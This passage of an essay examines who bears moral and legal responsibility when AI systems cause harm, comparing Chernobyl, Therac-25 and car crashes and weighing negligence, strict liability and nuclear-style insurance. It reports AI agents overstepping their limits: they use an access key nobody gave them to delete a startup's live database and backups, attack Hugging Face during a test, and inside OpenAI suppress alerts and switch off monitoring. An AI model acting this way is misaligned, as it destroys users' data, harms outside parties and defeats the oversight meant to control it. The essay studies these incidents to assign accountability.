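
The percentages also depend on how finely authors divide the risks. Suppose a document lists three risks due to AI systems and one, "crime", due to people. People then account for 25% of the listed risks. If the next edition splits "crime" into fraud, blackmail, hacking, forgery and stalking, their share rises to five out of eight, or 62.5%, although the risks themselves haven't changed.

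The coders also have to choose one main cause, or "other", for harms that need both a person and a machine. In the two-by-two example, they would have to put all 50 units under one heading. *TASRA* (2023) avoids this by sorting the risks of AI to society mainly by what the creators of a technology intended and whether the technology serves those intentions. It keeps a separate type for harms that no single institution is mainly responsible for creating.

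The counts are better evidence of what experts focused on. In the first edition of the repository, 65% of the risks arose after deployment and only 10% before it, while the timing of the rest was unclear. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so it would have counted as a pre-deployment risk.

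## Who is to blame when no one intended the harm?

Early on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. The reactor exploded. Nobody had intended harm, but experts still had to say who was at fault, and they revised their judgment within six years.

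### Two verdicts on Chernobyl

That August, Soviet scientists explained the accident to foreign experts in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, relied on their account in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1. INSAG-1 blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", made worse by features of the reactor. The operators had supposedly run the reactor at a forbidden low power, switched off safety systems and withdrawn nearly all the control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. INSAG warned that its findings were provisional. According to an article in the trade magazine NEI, Western nuclear experts also stressed human error while trying to reassure the public that such an accident couldn't happen in their own countries.

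INSAG revised its verdict in *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), known as INSAG-7. The most important new fact was about the control rods, which had graphite sections at their lower ends. When the operators pressed the emergency button with the rods fully withdrawn, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs neutrons better than graphite does, so the reaction there sped up before the rods could slow it. INSAG thought this had probably been decisive. Engineers had noticed the flaw in 1983 at another plant, Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised to correct it, but never did. The Soviet scientists left it out of their account in Vienna.

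Several of the operators' supposed violations were also in fact permitted. No rule had forbidden running the reactor at low power, the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling, and the plant's procedures required the operators to block one of the automatic shutdowns. The operators did break the rule on how much control rod capacity had to stay in the core, but they didn't know how much this mattered for safety. The computer that calculated this capacity was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

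INSAG still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". When the operators couldn't reach the planned 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot and went ahead at 200. But INSAG now put more weight on the reactor's design and on a poor safety culture, meaning careless attitudes and practices among the designers and regulators as well as at the plant. Dyatlov (1995), in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, complained that even this version was inaccurate. Both Dyatlov, who had supervised the test and gone to prison for it, and the officials who supplied the first account had a personal interest in who was blamed.

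INSAG changed its verdict because it learned more about who had known of the danger and who could have removed it. In 1986 the operators seemed to have knowingly ignored the rules. By 1992 it was clear that the designers had known of a danger that the operators were unaware of.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six massive overdoses to patients in the United States and Canada, some of whom died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. A typical single dose was about 200 rads, but a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000.

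The previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks that stopped the beam if the machine was set up incorrectly. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which a single programmer had written. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. Investigators later found related faults in the Therac-20's software, but that machine's locks had prevented injuries.

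In Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds and indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed the key to continue, which was standard practice, and this repeated until the machine shut down. Operators were used to such stops, which happened about 40 times on some days at one clinic. The error message was often just the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. An operator involved in another overdose testified that her instructors had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

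These operators helped to cause the injuries but were hardly to blame. AECL is harder to excuse. It had sent an engineer to investigate the Hamilton case in the summer of 1985. Yet in February 1986, when a hospital in Yakima, Washington, suspected an overdose, the company replied that this was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses within the next seven weeks. Before Hamilton, AECL might have said that it had not foreseen the danger, but afterwards it was partly responsible for its own ignorance. An accident with many causes can still be somebody's fault, even though, as Leveson and Turner warn, naming a single cause is usually a serious mistake.

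### The responsibility gap

In both cases, investigators found people who had known of a danger or should have looked for it. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be no such people when the machine involved can learn.

His argument starts from the idea that we can fairly blame people only for what they could foresee and control. With an ordinary machine, we can work out who had control from the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Everybody knows that candles burn, so the owner is responsible if one sets fire to the curtains, but the maker is responsible if it explodes, because no owner expects that. A machine that goes on learning after its sale changes its own behaviour, so neither the maker nor the owner can foresee or control what it does. He concludes that nobody is to blame for the harm it causes.

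Matthias describes a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. In another of his examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. Matthias doesn't regard such errors as ordinary faults, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

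Today's language models fit this description imperfectly, since developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it, which stops it learning. But its behaviour is still hard to foresee, because nobody can read from the weights what the model will do, and an agent's behaviour also depends on the files and web pages it comes across.

### Sparrow's killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. He imagines a robotic aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. This would be a war crime if a human pilot did it, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when a machine does.

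The programmers may not be to blame, because they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. Also, the more the aircraft decides for itself, the less they determine what it does, and we don't hold parents responsible for what their grown-up children do. It makes more sense to blame the commander, because an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will miss. Sparrow thinks this reasoning holds for existing weapons. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, a court would be punishing the commander for a decision the commander didn't make. That leaves the machine, and Sparrow thinks we can punish only something that can suffer. If a machine's suffering mattered as much as a soldier's, sending it to war in a soldier's place would also defeat the purpose.

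Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone can be held responsible for their deaths. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the speed of battle to make this impractical.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent idea, but his comparison with child soldiers suggests the idea is coherent. Children make real decisions in battle, so their commanders don't fully control them, but they are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison causes a different problem for Sparrow, because we still blame someone when a child soldier kills a civilian. We blame the adults who armed the child, and we blame them more because the child could not fully understand what it was doing.

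### Apologies from a machine

Some AI systems already accept blame. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The Russian headline quotes the model as admitting blame.

Philosophers disagree about whether such an admission could ever be true. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes one camp that thinks a sufficiently complex AI system could in principle be a moral agent, and another that thinks current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) takes the second view, arguing that moral responsibility requires the ability to make commitments of one's own, which language models lack. The database case fits this argument, because a person who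 apologises sincerely commits to being more careful, but another copy of the model may start work the next minute without any record of the apology. Even if the first camp is right, the people who gave the model access to the database may also be to blame.

### Replies to the gap

The child soldiers point to the simplest reply, which is that releasing something you know to be unpredictable can itself be blameworthy. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes data once in a million tasks, and customers give it 20 million tasks a year:

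20,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 20 deletions a year

The developer cannot know which customers will lose their data, but it can be almost certain that some will. If the errors are independent, the chance of a year without any is about 2 in a billion (e⁻²⁰). Matthias thinks statistics like these don't settle who is responsible, because they don't guarantee that no error will occur. But we blame a driver who races through a town at night, even though he can't know whom he will hit either. Matthias also allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without proper warnings. This reply closes much of the responsibility gap, but not all of it, because a developer that tested carefully, warned its customers and released a useful product may have done nothing wrong, even if it knew that some harm would follow.

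Organisations can also be responsible as wholes. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by pointing out that armies already spread responsibility along a chain of command. A company may also know something that no individual in it fully understands, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. And it can make a decision that most of its members oppose. Suppose three managers vote on whether an agent is ready for release:

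| | Are the tests good enough? | Is the monitoring good enough? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's policy is to release an agent whenever a majority accepts each condition, it will release this one, although two of the three managers think it unsafe. Those two can truthfully say they opposed the release, and the first manager can say that one vote wasn't enough. It makes sense to blame the company, which can change its policy and compensate the victims. But blaming only the company would excuse whoever wrote the policy.

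*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) mentions a proof by Braham and van Hees that, for decisions of this kind, any procedure that leaves no responsibility gap and doesn't fragment responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one person decides. INSAG-1 had similarly recommended giving one senior member of a nuclear plant's operating staff complete authority over safety.

Someone could also volunteer to take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person who accepts a prestigious post could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. Victims would then at least have someone who must face them and explain. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty, any more than a false confession does. The arrangement is fair only if the volunteer has the power to keep the machine switched off, since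 otherwise they would be taking the blame for other people's decisions.

Finally, some gaps in responsibility may be acceptable. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a Mars rover in a hole while steering it during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. That seems reasonable when the people who took the risk also bear the loss. It is harder to accept in the case of Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

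### The moral crumple zone

Matthias and Sparrow worry that nobody will be to blame, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will be blamed. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they could barely control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

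In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose too far, and the wings lost lift. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and turned off the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus had known about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts. Two of the three pilots had also spent most of their careers watching an autopilot fly, so they had little practice flying without one.

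In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's system was driving. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, but that the safety driver might face charges.

Elish argues that the operators got more of the blame than their control over events justified, not that they were innocent. The safety driver had been looking down, and the pilots did stall the aircraft. A handful of famous accidents can't show how often operators get too much blame, and Elish offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample. By the time newspapers reported on it, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The first verdict on Chernobyl fits her description better, because it came within months and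 relied on officials who had reason to protect the reactor's reputation. People who must approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day are in a similar position to the safety driver, particularly if their employer expects them to be quick.

### An agent that deletes a company's records

In April 2026 a coding agent was doing a routine task at PocketOS, a startup. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Tom Smith, 2026) reports that the agent came across an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and then the backups. The agent later apologised, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026).

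Anthropic had developed the model, Claude Opus. Cursor, a coding tool from another company, ran it as an agent, and PocketOS was the user. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly divides an agent into the model, the software around it and the outside tools it uses, and points out that each reflects different people's intentions.

The developer of a model is in the best position to know how often the model uses a password that nobody gave it, because the developer can test this thousands of times. The developer can also train the model to stop and ask before doing anything irreversible, but knows nothing about a particular customer's database.

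The deployer knows that its customers will let the agent run commands on real systems. It can make the software ask for confirmation before any deletion, or block deletions altogether, but it can't easily tell which of a customer's databases matter or which access keys the customer's code contains.

A company that uses an agent can keep its access keys out of the code, give each key as few permissions as possible, and store a backup where no agent can reach it. But it can't judge how likely the agent is to go looking for a key unless the developer and the deployer tell the company.

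Each of the three could have taken a precaution that might have prevented or limited the loss, without knowing what the others knew. This weakens the case for a responsibility gap, which rests on the fact that nobody in this chain knew all the facts. If Smith's account is right, PocketOS was careless with its key and its backups. That doesn't excuse the developer or the deployer, because customers are often careless, and a company that sells an agent to thousands of them should expect it.

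What each party ought to know also changes over time. In the Opus 5 case that July, backups saved only part of the data. In September a user alleged that Anthropic's coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*). The next month an unsupervised agent reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker, though Cyera sells protection against this. These reports don't show how common such accidents are, but they make it hard for anyone in the chain, including the user, to claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

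### A gun without a shooter

People divide the blame for a shooting in a similar way. The maker is to blame if the gun goes off when somebody drops it, and the seller is to blame for selling it to a customer who has just threatened to kill his wife. But in most murders the shooter gets nearly all the blame, and the maker of a gun with no defect gets little or none, because only the shooter intended the death.

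Nobody intended the harm at PocketOS, so the closest comparison is a gun that goes off when somebody drops it. In that case we ask what the maker knew about the fault and whether the owner should have left the gun loaded. Matthias's rule about manuals leads to a similar conclusion. The owner of a gun takes over responsibility for it because it is well known that a gun fires when somebody pulls the trigger. No manual can describe everything a general-purpose agent will do, so control never passes completely to the user, and more of the responsibility stays with the developer and the deployer.

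A gun's maker has no control over the gun after selling it, and a developer that publishes a model's weights is in much the same position. But a developer that runs its own model can still correct it, so its duty of care continues for as long as it offers the model.

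## Should the law treat AI as it treats explosives and nuclear plants?

If a demolition firm's blast throws a rock through somebody's roof, an American court will make the firm pay, however careful it was. But a pedestrian hit by a cyclist normally has to show the cyclist was careless. Lawyers disagree about which rule should apply to AI developers. The choice matters most where there may be a responsibility gap, because a court can order a company to pay even if nobody was morally to blame.

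### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Most people who sue over an accident claim negligence. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm by that failure. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people should take any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose sprinklers would cost a warehouse $50,000 a year and remove a 1% yearly chance of a fire that would do $10 million of damage to the neighbours:

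1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 a year

By Hand's rule, a warehouse owner who does without sprinklers is negligent, since they would prevent twice as much harm as they cost.

Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the defendant's activity caused the harm. Product liability mixes strict liability with negligence. A manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect in its product, which may be a flaw in a single item, an unsafe design or a missing warning. It is liable for a flaw in a single item even if it was careful. But when courts judge a design or a warning, they often ask what a reasonable manufacturer would have done, which is close to a test for negligence.

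In 2026 the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan found in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence was the only one of these that clearly applied to AI developers in the United States. State courts have not settled whether software is a product. A federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in the first major chatbot case, which a mother brought against Character Technologies after her teenage son's suicide. The parties later settled. Even if other courts follow that judge, product liability mostly concerns things a company has supplied to somebody, so it would be little help to Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were part of an internal test.

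Negligence law has gaps too. A company usually has no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, so a customer defrauded by a badly tested AI sales agent may have no claim against its developer. Ramakrishnan proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. A jury could also infer negligence from a flagrant malfunction alone, as English judges did in an 1863 case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

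### The test for an abnormally dangerous activity

American courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting and storing explosives. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that many judges follow, defines these as activities that are not in common usage and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

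An activity doesn't meet the first condition just because it involves a deadly substance. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled on a leak of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because the leak was due to carelessness with the car and not to any unavoidable danger of the liquid. By that reasoning, the wrongly set switch at Graniteville was also a matter for negligence law. The same may be true of the attack on Hugging Face. The more clearly a victim shows that OpenAI could have prevented it with ordinary care, the weaker the argument that testing such agents is dangerous however careful the company is.

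Whether AI is in common usage depends on how one describes the activity. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train leading models. An activity can still be common if few companies do it. The Restatement counts the supply of electricity as common, even though only utilities do it, because their wires run through every neighbourhood. Ramakrishnan expects models with dangerous abilities to become more common as more companies learn to make them. The activity could therefore stop qualifying for strict liability as the danger spreads.

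Courts hold a firm that sets off dynamite strictly liable, but they have generally refused to extend that rule to those who sell or distribute dangerous items such as guns. A company that releases a model is in the seller's position when a customer misuses it, but a company that runs its own agents in a test is more like the firm that sets off the dynamite. Strict liability therefore fits the testing of hacking agents better than the sale of a chatbot, although the harm at Hugging Face was to data and not to people or buildings.

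### The argument for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil compared developing the most advanced AI to keeping a tiger or blasting with explosives. Weil mainly objects that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. When the driver of a large car runs somebody over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or required such a large car. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability for a disaster, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might fail.

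Following standard practice may not be enough when nobody yet knows how to make the product safe. A strictly liable developer would have to pay for harm its model caused even if it had taken every known precaution, so it would have a financial reason to delay releasing the model until someone invented better precautions.

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) made a similar case the week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack. AI companies report that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. These statements come close to meeting the Restatement's first condition. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a field where the research changes quickly. Under Porcaro's version, the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it might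 each be liable for the whole harm, so a victim could collect from either.

Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, admits that the doctrine has traditionally covered activities that risk injury or property damage, not financial loss or stolen data. Courts might apply it more broadly, particularly if a cyberattack caused physical harm, and state legislatures could extend it by statute.

Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that a court can already find it negligent to release a product at all. In 2014 Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the cases Ramakrishnan found, the AI developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan's reply is a good one where a chatbot has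 urged a child to commit suicide, because few juries would excuse the release of a product that its maker couldn't stop from doing that. It is weaker where a very useful model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, because a jury might decide that releasing the model was reasonable, and then the victims would get nothing from the developer.

### A model bill for catastrophes

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, which proposes a bill that would apply strict liability only to the worst cases. A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did at least $1 billion of damage to property or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The harm could come from one event or add up from separate incidents over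 12 months.

The bill would bar the developer from arguing that the model "acted on its own". California already has a similar rule for civil cases in general. The bill would make a company that publishes a model's weights liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions. It would also void contracts that oblige a customer to cover the developer's losses. Deployers and users would be exempt from the bill, but victims could still sue them for negligence under existing law.

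The bill covers only general-purpose models that are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The training threshold is easy to check but may miss the models the bill is meant to cover. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If one of those caused a catastrophe, the bill would not apply. A lower threshold would help only until training became more efficient again. A threshold based on what a model can do would last longer, but companies would argue over whether their models had crossed it.

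### Misuse and benefits to outsiders

People use general-purpose models for so many things that some of those uses are bound to be crimes. Ramakrishnan imagines one model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into somebody's cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes it much quicker to send emails, including emails that spread malicious software. A general rule of strict liability would make both developers pay, although hardly anyone thinks they should.

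The usual economic argument for strict liability is that a company should pay for all the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan objects that the company doesn't receive all the benefits it creates. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe to take. The answer may save a child's life, but it earns the company almost nothing. If the company has to pay whenever somebody uses such an answer to harm themselves, it will train the model to refuse, and worried parents will get no answer either. Vaccines are a precedent, since some manufacturers probably left the market because of liability.

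Defenders of strict liability, including Weil, answer that governments can subsidise the benefits separately. But a general subsidy wouldn't solve the problem, because even a heavily subsidised company would save money by refusing the question about medicine. Officials would have to reward particular kinds of answer, and it is hard to see how they could do this well.

One could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether the same is true of a model that finds flaws in complicated software, or in simple software. A court would have to weigh the risks of each ability against its benefits, as it does in a negligence case. This objection has less force against the Future of Life Institute's bill,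 which bases liability on how much harm was done and not on which ability caused it. The objection about misuse still applies, because a company could do everything right and be ruined by one terrorist among its customers.

Ramakrishnan wants developers to be liable for misuse only when they were at fault. A suit in Canada is closer to this idea because it concerns the company's own conduct, not simply a murderer's use of its product. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT.

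### Harm larger than the company's assets

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose that a company with $10 billion in assets can earn $500 million by releasing a model, and that the model has a 2% chance of doing $100 billion of damage. Precautions costing $150 million would reduce the chance to 1%. Nothing except keeping the model back would remove the rest. The precautions are reasonable by Hand's rule, because they prevent far more expected harm than they cost:

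1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

The table shows the company's expected profit in millions of dollars under different rules. It earns nothing if it keeps the model back.

| Rule | Release without precautions | Release with precautions | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if the company could pay in full | 500 − 2,000 = −1,500 | 500 − 150 − 1,000 = −650 | Keep the model back |
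| Strict liability, with $10 billion in assets | 500 − 200 = 300 | 500 − 150 − 100 = 250 | Release without precautions |
| Negligence, with $10 billion in assets | 500 − 200 = 300 | 500 − 150 = 350 | Release with precautions |

If the company could pay in full, strict liability would make it take the remaining 1% risk seriously, as Weil wants. But under strict liability a disaster would bankrupt this company whether or not it had taken the precautions, so they reduce its expected losses by only $100 million, which is less than they cost. Under negligence the precautions are worth the money, because a careful company owes nothing. This is Ramakrishnan's argument from insolvency. Under negligence, a company's lawyers can also tell their managers that good testing may save the firm.

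The negligence rule still leaves the public with an expected loss of $1 billion, more than the company earns. Releasing the model would be worthwhile for society only if outsiders gained more than $650 million from it. If they gained $1 billion, releasing it with precautions would be the best outcome, and only the negligence rule would lead to it.

That result also depends on courts noticing when a company has skipped its precautions. If they noticed only half the time, the expected cost of skipping them would fall from $200 million to $100 million, and the company would do better without them. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is kept inside the developer's laboratory. If the institute is right, a negligence rule loses much of its advantage.

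Weil has a different remedy for insolvency, which is to punish near misses. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company had taken. In the example, $90 billion of the harm would go unpaid in a disaster. If there were 1,000 near misses for every disaster, courts could make up the difference by charging $90 million for each:

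$90 billion ÷ 1,000 = $90 million

With only ten near misses per disaster, each would have to cost the company $9 billion, nearly everything it owns. Weil accepts that the method fails if near misses are rare, and that courts would need better ways of estimating the risk. American law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. An incident like the one at Hugging Face, where the harm was small and the possible harm large, would need a much higher ratio.

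### The incentive not to look for risks

A company that tests its product thoroughly may find evidence that a victim's lawyers can use against it. The results can show that the product could cause the injury and that the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had this reason not to investigate. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse for AI, because regulators force chemical companies to run tests, and the United States has no comparable requirement for AI developers.

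Strict liability would remove the need to prove that an AI company was careless, but victims would still have to prove that its model caused the harm. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights or let customers use the model only through its own servers. The servers keep records that might link the model to a cyberattack, but the company would have no records of how people used downloaded copies. Publishing the weights is the riskier choice, yet it would make the company harder to sue under both strict liability and negligence. Under negligence, a jury could at least count the decision to publish against the company.

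Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits alone are inadequate and in some ways make matters worse, so government or independent experts must check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong. This seems right under any liability rule, because no court can make a company disclose a danger it deliberately avoided discovering.

### Nuclear liability

Nuclear power stations have their own liability law because ordinary law would have left them uninsurable. In most countries with nuclear power, the operator is strictly liable for an accident and victims can't sue anyone else, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. A victim doesn't have to find out whether the fault lay with the operator or with the firm that made a valve, and suppliers don't each need insurance against a meltdown. The operator must carry insurance, and in many countries the law caps its liability.

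The American version is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It doesn't bar suits against suppliers, but the operator's insurance covers whoever is liable, which has much the same effect. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. Operators therefore have a financial reason to worry about each other's safety. If damages exceed that total, Congress has promised to consider further help. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

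Japan sets no limit on the operator's liability, but this didn't mean that the operator of Fukushima could pay. Its compulsory cover was 120 billion yen per site, while compensation has exceeded 10 trillion yen:

120 billion ÷ 10 trillion = 1.2%

A state-backed fund provided much of the rest. If an accident is large enough, taxpayers bear part of the cost whether or not the law caps liability.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposed applying the nuclear liability system to the most advanced AI. Developers would have to buy insurance and would have strict but limited liability for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable for these events. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation, as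 nuclear insurers have done.

The company in the earlier example shows what this would achieve. Suppose it has to insure itself for $16 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is $320 million without precautions and $160 million with them. In millions of dollars, the company's profit is:

Without precautions: 500 − 320 = 180

With precautions: 500 − 150 − 160 = 190

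The company now has barely enough reason to take the precautions, and with a cap below $15 billion it wouldn't take them. It still releases the model, because the cap spares it most of the cost of the remaining risk. Weil objects to the nuclear system for this reason. A cap makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but it makes less sense if liability is meant to prevent catastrophes. Weil adds that regulators know how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would do the same for AI.

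Insurers would also have to set premiums without a record of past accidents, and the results above depend on insurers being able to tell careful developers from careless ones. Channelling has a drawback too. At PocketOS, the company that deployed the agent and the company that used it could both have prevented the loss, and a rule that made only the developer pay would give them less reason to try. Trout's proposal largely avoids this problem by leaving ordinary accidents to ordinary law. For catastrophes, compulsory insurance is the most useful part of the nuclear system to copy, because strict liability alone has little effect on a company that would be bankrupt anyway.

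### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. It does not rely on product liability or on strict liability for dangerous activities.

A public nuisance is something that interferes with the health, comfort or property of a whole community, such as a polluted river or a blocked road. The state can ask a court to end it before anyone is hurt. According to Bonta, OpenAI's unsafe testing is a nuisance because it endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. The unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public by promising secure tests under constant oversight.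 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. He says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. If that is true, there is no responsibility gap, and a negligence claim by Hugging Face might succeed too, if the court recognised a duty to prevent this kind of loss. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

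OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and a new system for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. In a negligence case, showing that competitors had the same problem would not be a sufficient defense. In 1932 Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for failing to equip them with working radios, although few tugs had them, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

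The reply about publishing reports deserves more sympathy. Bonta uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer, as Ramakrishnan fears. A court could reduce this danger by ordering OpenAI to keep investigating and reporting such incidents.

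No court has applied nuisance doctrine to an AI test, so the outcome of the nuisance claim is hard to predict. California cities and counties used the doctrine successfully against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, which agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. But in 2021 a California judge rejected a similar claim against makers of opioid painkillers.

### Benavides v. Tesla

American jurors have already divided blame for a fatal crash between a person and an automated system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it.

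McGee settled with the victims. Benavides's family and Angulo then sued Tesla under product liability law, arguing that Autopilot's design was defective and that the company had not warned drivers properly. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator and so overriding part of the system. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share:

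33% × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

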